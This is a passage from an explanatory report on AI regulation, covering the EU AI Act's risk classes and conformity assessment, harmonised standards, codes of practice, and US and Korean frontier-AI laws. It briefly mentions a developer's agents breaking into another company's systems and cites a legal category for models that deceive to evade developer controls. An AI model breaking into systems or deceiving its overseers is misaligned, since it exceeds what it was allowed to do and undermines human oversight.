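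Frameworks also place no duties on deployers. The developer may have tested its model thoroughly for dangerous knowledge of biology, but Northmoor decides which payment accounts the agent can reach, and the shop decides whether a clerk approves large refunds. Neither signed the framework, and the developer may never learn what they chose.

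## How statutes classify and assess AI systems

The EU's AI Act applies to Northmoor and the shop even though neither signed the model developer's safety framework. Their duties under the Act depend mostly on what each AI system is for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems.

| Class | What puts a system there | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
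| Banned | One of nine practices in Article 5 | Nobody may sell or use AI for that practice |
| High-risk | A safety role in certain regulated products (Annex I), or a use on the Annex III list | Detailed requirements, conformity assessment and monitoring |
| Transparency | Direct contact with people, or synthetic content (Article 50) | Disclosure or labelling |
| Everything else | None of the above | Almost no duties beyond supporting staff's AI literacy |

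A system can be high-risk and owe transparency duties as well.

The banned practices include harmful manipulation, social scoring, untargeted collection of facial images, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to add the ninth, which applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A provider can break this ban without intending its image generator to produce such material, if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of producing such material.

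An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs third-party assessment under the EU laws listed there. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. A program that stops lift doors closing on a passenger counts as one, but a program that schedules lifts to shorten waiting times counts only if its failure would endanger somebody.

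Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Northmoor's tool for ranking job applicants is on the list. Its refund agent isn't, but because the agent writes to customers, Article 50 requires Northmoor to design it to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

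Article 50 also requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-detectable form, and users to disclose deepfakes. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, objects that the people most responsible for fraud are the least likely to apply a label. Provider marking partly addresses this because it doesn't depend on the user's honesty, but people need a tool to see the mark.

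### Intended purpose and the exemptions

The provider defines a system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, which gives it a lot of control over how the system is classified. The European Commission has tried to limit that control. According to its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the marketing promotes those uses. A system presented as suitable for almost anything is also high-risk if the provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly when those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

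This reading closes a loophole, but it could also make many general office assistants high-risk, because their makers advertise them as suitable for almost anything. A provider could argue in court that the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and that the Commission has extended that definition to uses the provider merely failed to rule out. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

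The EU AI Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared in May. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had still not adopted a final version by 20 November.

A system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page with the original text of that article, sets out four conditions, of which the system must meet at least one:

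- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in earlier human decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence them without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a single layout would probably qualify. Northmoor's ranking tool wouldn't, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as performance at work. The draft guidelines interpret "preparatory" narrowly. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, a system that points a person to relevant data may qualify, but one that makes a specific recommendation doesn't.

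Having a person make the final decision doesn't change the class either. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't alter a system's purpose and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The rule is sensible, since a recruiter with 400 applications may never open those the tool ranked last.

The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but the 2026 amendments removed the summary of those reasons from the registration form. A rejected applicant can look up which exemption the provider claimed, but only the authorities can demand the full assessment.

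### How the classes apply to agents

Since July 2026, an annex to the AI Act has listed codes for the types of AI that an outside assessor may be competent to examine, and one code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". Resilient Cyber's complaint that the Act never mentions AI agents is therefore slightly out of date, but the Act has no class or duty specific to agents.

The draft guidelines address the possibility that providers might avoid the rules by splitting a task among agents. For example, one agent might collect a loan applicant's bank statements, another estimate the applicant's income, and a third recommend whether to lend. Enzai, a compliance vendor, quotes a passage under which "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" form part of one high-risk system if the actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The provider therefore can't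 avoid the rules by arguing that each agent does only a small job. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, thinks the draft still leaves some room to exclude strictly procedural functions, especially those that a provider supplies separately.

A customer can also change a system's risk class. If the shop adapts Northmoor's refund agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent is judging creditworthiness, which is on the Annex III list, and the shop takes on a provider's duties. Northmoor then has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. This rule works well for a deliberate change of purpose, but it is harder to apply to an agent that follows loosely worded instructions, because a clerk could repurpose it in one sentence without realising that the shop had become a provider.

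### Who assesses a high-risk system

The Act has two conformity assessment procedures of its own. In the internal control procedure (Annex VI), the provider does all the checking. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets them, and confirms that its design process and post-market monitoring plan match the documentation.

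Under Annex VII, a notified body checks the quality management system and the documentation. It can examine the training and test data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If those steps aren't enough, it can demand access to the trained model. It then issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for an Annex III system, and carries out periodic audits.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
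| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| Products such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the product's own law requires; most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly |

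In seven of the eight Annex III areas, no outside body examines a system before its release, even if it grades exams or ranks job applicants. Providers assess these systems themselves, and a public authority may check their assessments later. Providers also decide whether their systems are high-risk.

Notified bodies may have more work at first than the table suggests. A toymaker may check its own product only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's equivalent specifications, covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system itself. Self-assessment of biometric systems depends on standards in a similar way. EN 18286 covers only quality management, and the other standards for the Act are still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Until those standards are available, or the Commission writes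 specifications instead, both toymakers and providers of biometric systems will need outside assessment.

The case for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system best and signs a declaration that makes it legally responsible. Outside assessors with AI expertise are scarce, and compulsory outside assessment could delay thousands of systems without improving them much. Authorities can still demand documents, data and, in some circumstances, source code, and impose large fines.

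This argument depends on authorities knowing which systems to investigate. Parents notice when a toy breaks, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns that a tool made the error. Self-assessment is weakest where harm is least visible, and harm is hard to see in several Annex III areas. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, so the legislators seem to have foreseen that self-assessment might not be enough.

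### A credit score from design to monitoring

Larkfield, a fictional company, sells software that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. A bank uses the score to decide whom to lend to. Larkfield is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Once the high-risk duties apply, they would go through these steps:

1. Larkfield checks that its software is an AI system. It learned from past loans how to predict defaults, so it infers its outputs instead of only following rules that a person wrote.
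2. It checks the banned practices. A score based on income and debts is lawful, but one that penalised applicants for unrelated social behaviour could be illegal social scoring.
3. It classifies the system. Annex III covers software that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons, except for detecting financial fraud. William Fry, a law firm, notes that extra functions don't change the class. No exemption is available, because scoring a person's finances is profiling.
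4. It meets the requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and sets up a quality management system.
5. It carries out the internal control procedure. No notified body takes part.
6. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, which can be digital, and registers the system in the EU database.
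7. The bank assesses how its use of the score could affect people's fundamental rights and notifies the authority of the results. It assigns trained staff to oversee the system, keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and tells applicants that it uses a high-risk system.
8. Larkfield monitors the score's performance and reports serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These can include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination.

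The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy at step 4 but doesn't give a figure. Larkfield chooses how to measure accuracy and declares the results in its instructions. It also has to look for bias, which is difficult without data on characteristics such as ethnicity. The 2026 amendments rewrote the rule that allows providers to use such data if no other data would be adequate. Larkfield has to restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

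At step 7, a rejected applicant can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. The bank may reuse parts of its data protection assessment. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes the overlap with existing banking law as a key challenge, since banks already follow strict rules on the models they use. To reduce this overlap, the Act lets a bank that builds its own score meet many of the quality management duties by following banking rules on internal governance. The bank's financial supervisor normally enforces the Act too.

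Monitoring at step 8 can find errors in the scores of people who received loans, but not in the scores of people who were rejected. If the bank lends to 2,000 people whom the software rated at a 3% risk of default, it should expect about 60 defaults. If defaults are independent of each other, chance alone would rarely push the number above 75, so 95 defaults would be a strong sign that the score was too optimistic. But the bank never lent to the applicants it rejected, so nobody sees how many would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of them, but that costs money and the Act doesn't require it, so the monitoring protects the bank better than it protects the applicants.

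If Larkfield substantially modifies the software, it has to repeat the conformity assessment. Changes it planned and included in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so it could retrain the model every month without a new assessment if it documented the method beforehand. An agent's provider could try to do the same for new tools, but it would have to predict which tools its customers will connect.

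### Separate duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates the language model behind Northmoor's agent regardless of how it is used. According to the National Law Review, Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose "systemic risk".

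Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These legal duties resemble several promises that the big developers already make in their safety frameworks.

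The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations on numbers). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, and a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk.

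Computing power is a crude measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it two years ago. But developers can estimate training compute before training begins, whereas the capability thresholds in company frameworks require tests that may be ambiguous. Compute is a reasonable initial filter, provided that the Commission uses its power to update the threshold.

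Northmoor doesn't become a model provider by renting the model. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission supervises these developers itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties. It can also request documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Legal 500's article of 20 November describes the power to fine but reports no fines. The Commission may have used its other powers, since requests for documents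 don't have to be public, but outsiders can't yet judge how it will enforce the duties. For now, it points developers towards a voluntary Code of Practice.

### The new dates and who enforces them

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

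| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems released before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
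| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the remaining standards are late again.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If Larkfield sells the first copy of its software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment once the duties apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption spares companies from reassessing old products all at once, but it also gives Larkfield a reason to release early and change little. Lenders need to update their scores as the economy changes, so the benefit will probably shrink over time in lending.

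National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems. The main exception is systems made by the same company or corporate group as the model they run on, such as a developer's own chat assistant. The Commission's AI Office usually has exclusive authority over these systems. It can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Northmoor rents its model from another company, so its refund agent remains under national supervision.

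Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. For breaching the high-risk rules, a large company with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million, and a small one with €10 million in turnover up to €300,000.

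### South Korea's lighter design

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also uses a list of areas. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and loan screening. Larkfield's software could therefore be subject to special duties in both South Korea and France.

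Under South Korean law, a company first decides for itself whether its system is high-impact, but it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. A high-impact system needs a risk management plan, a way to explain its results where technically feasible, user protection measures, human oversight and records. Companies need only make an effort to assess the effects on basic rights and to obtain certification. The law has no list of banned practices and no equivalent of the CE mark.

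Developers of very large models have safety duties too, but the computing threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The Korean law also aims to promote the AI industry, and its defenders can argue that light duties give regulators time to learn which rules work before mistakes become serious. European companies would also benefit from official confirmation of a system's class, since they can ask authorities questions but remain responsible for classifying their own systems. But a fine of €20,000 won't deter a large company that expects to save more by ignoring the rule, so Korea's approach depends much more on companies' goodwill or pressure from customers than Europe's does.

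### Do lists misjudge risk?

Dhiman reports that scholars commonly criticize the AI Act for classifying systems by whether their purpose appears on a list drawn up in advance, rather than by how likely or severe the harm is in practice. The Act therefore treats a system that a small lender uses to score 300 people a year as high-risk, but not a refund agent that handles 20,000 payments a month for online shops, even though a 1% error rate would mean 200 wrong payments a month.

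The severity of errors matters as well as their number, because being refused a mortgage can change someone's life and a wrong €40 refund usually doesn't. But severity doesn't explain some of the gaps in the list. It covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, which many people need to get to work. It covers credit scores but wouldn't cover a landlord's tool for ranking tenants unless the tool also judged their creditworthiness.

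Defenders of lists reply that nobody can reliably measure the probability of harm before a system is in use. A law based on measured risk would have to rely on the provider's own estimate, and two companies could give identical products different classes. With a list, a competitor, a regulator or a rejected applicant can usually work out the class from the product's advertisement, and a company knows its duties before it starts to build. These are strong reasons to start from a list. The exemptions in Article 6 correct some cases in which the list is too broad, but they do not add uses that it omits.

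Defenders also point out that the list can change. The Commission must review it every year and can add uses without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend. But it can add only uses that fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. Tenant screening might fit under essential services. A refund agent for online shops fits none of the eight areas, so adding it would take new legislation. The ban on intimate images shows that legislators can act quickly. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 didn't include it, but the Parliament and the member states' governments added it during negotiations, and it became law the following July. Public outrage at "nudification" apps probably helped, and misdirected refunds are unlikely to cause similar outrage.

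## How voluntary texts gain legal force

The AI Act requires credit-scoring software to have an appropriate level of accuracy and its maker to have a quality management system, but it gives few details of either. Lawmakers often leave such details to texts written by standards bodies, expert groups or the companies themselves, and then give those texts legal consequences. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the AI Act borrows this method from product safety rules rather than from the EU's earlier digital laws, such as its data protection regulation.

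The EU and several US states use four main methods:

| Method | Example | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | EN 18286 under the AI Act | An authority has to show that a company that followed the text still broke the law |
| Code of practice | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | A company can rely on the code to show that it complies |
| Duty to follow one's own framework | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | The state can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework |
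| Legal defence | Texas's AI law; Colorado's repealed one | Following a recognised framework can help a company avoid liability |

### How EN 18286 got its legal effect

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. The two bodies reported significant delays in September 2024. On 23 June 2025, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that matched the final law. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later, and the two bodies missed it.

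The request covers ten areas and sets rules for drafting. Each standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and identifies any relevant requirement it leaves out. A clause that merely refers to another standard can't claim that standard's coverage. These rules matter because the presumption applies only to the requirements a standard covers.

The joint committee, JTC 21, sent out a draft of EN 18286 for comment in October 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the bodies' technical boards adopted exceptional measures that month to speed up the delayed standards. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry with part of the draft, shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption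 to 12 July. The Commission then cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the presumption of conformity became available on 14 October.

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. It counts as harmonised before then, as soon as a European body adopts it at the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* was therefore correct to announce the publication of the "first harmonized European standard" for the Act before the Commission had cited it. A company has to check the Official Journal to find out whether the presumption applies.

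### What a provider gains by following it

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption shifts the regulatory burden of proof to public authorities. For example, an authority might doubt that Larkfield, the fictional maker of credit-scoring software, has an adequate procedure for handling serious incidents. If Larkfield designed the procedure from scratch, it has to explain why the procedure satisfies the Act. If it followed EN 18286, the authority has to identify a requirement of the Act that the procedure does not meet.

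Larkfield still has to prove that it followed the standard. It doesn't need a certificate to do this, but a good audit could help. An authority that finds missing incident records doesn't need to rebut the presumption, because Larkfield hasn't met the condition for it.

The standard is also optional, so Larkfield could design its own system. The 2026 amendments extended a simplified way of meeting the quality management duty from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies.

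EN 18286's Annex ZA shows how far the presumption can reach. It matches the standard to Article 17(1) of the Act, which lists 13 elements of a quality management system, such as testing procedures, data management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The October 2025 draft has clauses on all of these. The annex doesn't claim to cover Article 17(2) to (4):

- Article 17(2) says that the system should be proportionate to the size of the provider.
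- Article 17(3) lets a company that already runs a quality system under another EU law build the AI Act's requirements into it.
- Article 17(4) contains the allowance for banks and other financial institutions.

Leaving these paragraphs out makes sense because they adjust the duty instead of adding to it, but the omission affects small companies. If Larkfield drops part of a clause because it has only 12 employees, it will probably have to defend that decision under Article 17(2) without being able to rely on the presumption.

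The presumption also doesn't cover how well the software performs. Suppose Larkfield follows EN 18286 in full and its score wrongly rejects 12% of creditworthy self-employed applicants. Following the standard supports Larkfield's claim that it had procedures for testing the score and correcting faults. Article 15 governs whether the score is accurate enough, and no cited standard covers that article.

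### The gap between Article 40 and Article 17

EN 18286, the only standard the Commission has cited for the Act, may not create a presumption of conformity at all. Article 40(1) gives the presumption to high-risk systems that follow cited standards, but only for "the requirements set out in Section 2 of this Chapter". Section 2 contains Articles 8 to 15, on matters such as risk management and accuracy. EN 18286 covers Article 17, on quality management, which is in Section 3 with the other duties of providers. On a literal reading, the presumption doesn't apply to Article 17.

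The Commission's 2025 request contains the same mismatch. One recital, an introductory paragraph explaining a law's reasons, limits the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. In another, the Commission asks for standards that also cover Article 17.

Arthur Cox reads the citation as giving a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and most providers will probably do the same. This reading is well supported, because the Commission's citation would otherwise achieve little. Article 17 also requires providers to list the standards they apply, so the legislators clearly expected standards to have a role in quality management. In addition, a recital in the European Union's 2026 amendments on companies with duties under both sections refers to standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations".

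There is also a good argument for the literal reading. Article 40(1) extends the presumption to the obligations of general-purpose model providers, which are in another chapter, so the legislators knew how to include obligations from outside Section 2 and didn't include those in Section 3. A recital can help interpret an article but can't rewrite it, and the Commission can't use an implementing decision to extend a legal effect beyond what the Act grants.

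The question won't matter in practice before December 2027, when the first high-risk duties apply. If a court adopted the literal reading, EN 18286 would still be strong evidence of compliance, because the Commission has compared it with the Act and accepted it, but Larkfield would have to prove that it complied. The EU's legislators could remove the doubt by adding Section 3 to Article 40(1), which would be much cheaper than waiting for a court case.

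### Why ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have the same effect

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC allows harmonised standards to build on international ones only if they are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. Adapting ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, could have saved time, but the Commission concluded that its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires.

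ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's general definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty, an effect that can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to consider harm to individuals but lets it weigh that harm alongside its own objectives. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 equates quality with meeting all the Act's requirements for providers, so a company can't treat a legal duty as one consideration among several.

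A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse parts of its management system. The draft includes an annex that matches the clauses of the two standards, and it recommends building the draft's requirements into existing processes. Northmoor, the fictional maker of the applicant-ranking tool, could keep its document controls, internal audits and management reviews, and add what is specific to the Act.

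EN 18286 covers only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. The other nine, whose standards are still in preparation, are risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 refers readers to the unfinished risk management standard for more information on fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a guide to how the standards fit together, but their *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* says the guide won't lead to a presumption of conformity.

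Other shortcuts are available in the meantime. A system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements as far as its declaration under that law covers them. Makers of machinery may temporarily use standards cited under the AI Act to claim a presumption of conformity under the separate law on machinery. The Commission's request for standards in the nine missing areas expires on 28 February 2027, so it may have to extend the request, as it did with the first one.

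### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The standards now in development are for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the AI Act provides for codes of practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published in July 2025, after thirteen independent experts led the drafting with input from more than 1,000 participants. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

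A company that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission that it meets them in another adequate way.

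Signing the code doesn't give a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. If the Commission accuses a signatory of breaking the Act, the signatory can point to the code, but the burden of proof doesn't shift as it would with a cited standard. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve codes through an implementing act, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission and the member states' AI Board still assess whether a code is adequate.

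About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta is partly right, because the code contains many specific measures that the Act doesn't mention, and a company that refuses them can expect more questions from its regulator. But the Act's duties are so general that any workable code has to be more specific, and Meta remains free to propose its own methods.

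The safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety and security framework, much like the ones developers already publish. It also calls for independent outside evaluation of models, with some exceptions, whereas Google DeepMind's framework lets the company decide whether to seek it.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines the commitment that requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. In other industries internal audit usually provides this assurance, but most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded earned no marks for it. The Commission's report interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret statutes, by the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related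 law, and the purpose, and turns its conclusions into a checklist. A company that signed the code as a broad statement of good practice may now find officials interpreting individual words.

A second voluntary code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* suggests that it may become a benchmark for regulators and customers, and notes that the Commission's public list of signatories gives companies an incentive to join. A company that hasn't signed may have to explain why to customers, even though no law requires it to sign.

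### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer to write its own framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same, after amendments |
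| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new state office for oversight |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights, and manages risks from using its models internally. It must comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for a breach of the framework or a materially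 misleading statement about compliance. The law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53 wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pause pledge in February 2026. The law requires a developer to follow its current framework and explain any changes, but the developer can still weaken its promises.

In the same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as "High" in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and argued that those safeguards were meant for models that also had long-range autonomy. Fortune reported that the relevant wording was ambiguous. An Attorney General who wanted to sue would therefore first have to persuade a court that the framework required the safeguards for this model.

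The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, because the state can easily prove a breach of a measurable limit but not of a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations". A company can also keep its more ambitious commitments out of the document it writes to comply with the law, and Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic did this.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that disclosure was the purpose. Before the law, a developer could publish nothing, or abandon its framework without telling anyone. Now the public can compare frameworks, employees who report dangers have legal protection, and developers take a legal risk if they make false statements to reassure investors or customers. These are real gains, but the maximum fine of $1 million is small. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour, so reputational damage will probably deter it more.

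Incident reporting has a narrow scope as well. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

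Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Only the last item could have applied, and lawyers could dispute every part of it. OpenAI published a report anyway, but a law meant to give the state early warning should probably cover a large break-in by a developer's own agents, even if nobody is hurt.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and reduced the fines. The ban would have let a court judge whether a release was too dangerous, whereas the final law mostly requires developers to do what they said they would do. The new oversight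 office may make the law more effective over time, since a permanent staff could learn which frameworks are too vague to check. Developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News.

### Following a framework as a legal defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 tried to reward companies for adopting standards. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It gave them a defence if they found and fixed a violation themselves, through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and were following the NIST AI RMF or another recognised framework such as ISO/IEC 42001.

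Suppose Northmoor's ranking tool had unlawfully marked down older applicants in Denver. Under the Act, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have protected Northmoor only if it had also discovered and corrected the problem. This requirement was sensible because it rewarded the behaviour the certificate is supposed to encourage. The defence applied only to the Attorney General's enforcement of the Act, so a rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary employment law.

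The defence had two weaknesses. The NIST framework is a set of suggestions, so a court would have had to decide what it means to comply with it. The Act also referred to the latest version of the framework, so NIST, a federal agency, could have changed the effect of a Colorado law by revising its guidance. For example, the Trump administration planned to drop diversity from that guidance, which would have been an odd change to make to a law against discrimination.

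No court had to deal with these problems, because Colorado postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026, then repealed it in the 2026 legislative session and replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions. Companies that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 to qualify for the defence kept their management systems but lost the legal benefit.

Texas still has a defence of this kind. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. A company that finds the violation through its own testing can use the defence without following any framework. The Texas law mostly bans intentional misconduct, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Northmoor wouldn't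 break that rule by accidentally marking down older applicants, so it wouldn't need the defence. A company that set out to discriminate is unlikely to have a careful risk management programme, so the defence will rarely decide a case.

### Laws and bills on outside audits

Lawmakers have begun to look to outside auditors to decide whether a company followed a framework. Illinois's SB 315 brings independent audits into the regulation of large AI developers. This addresses a weakness of SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors but doesn't require it to hire any. An auditor can find a skipped test before an accident reveals it. But if the audit checks the developer against its own framework, a vague framework will be as much of a problem for the auditor as for the Attorney General.

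California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage. Supporters could argue that this defence gives developers a stronger reason to accept outside checks than a $1 million fine does.

The main danger of giving certified developers legal protection is that certifiers would compete for their business, and developers would prefer the easiest test. The state could withdraw a lenient certifier's designation, but it might not notice the problem until somebody had been hurt, and the injured person would then face a defence based on the bad certificate. The protection should at least not apply when the certifier didn't test for the danger that caused the injury.

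AB 1405, another California bill, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, follow rules on conflicts of interest, and face public reports of misconduct. Enrolment is weaker than accreditation, but it would give customers a list to check and the state a way to remove bad auditors. Any scheme that attaches legal protection to an audit needs a similar system.

### An accord with no legal force

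On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

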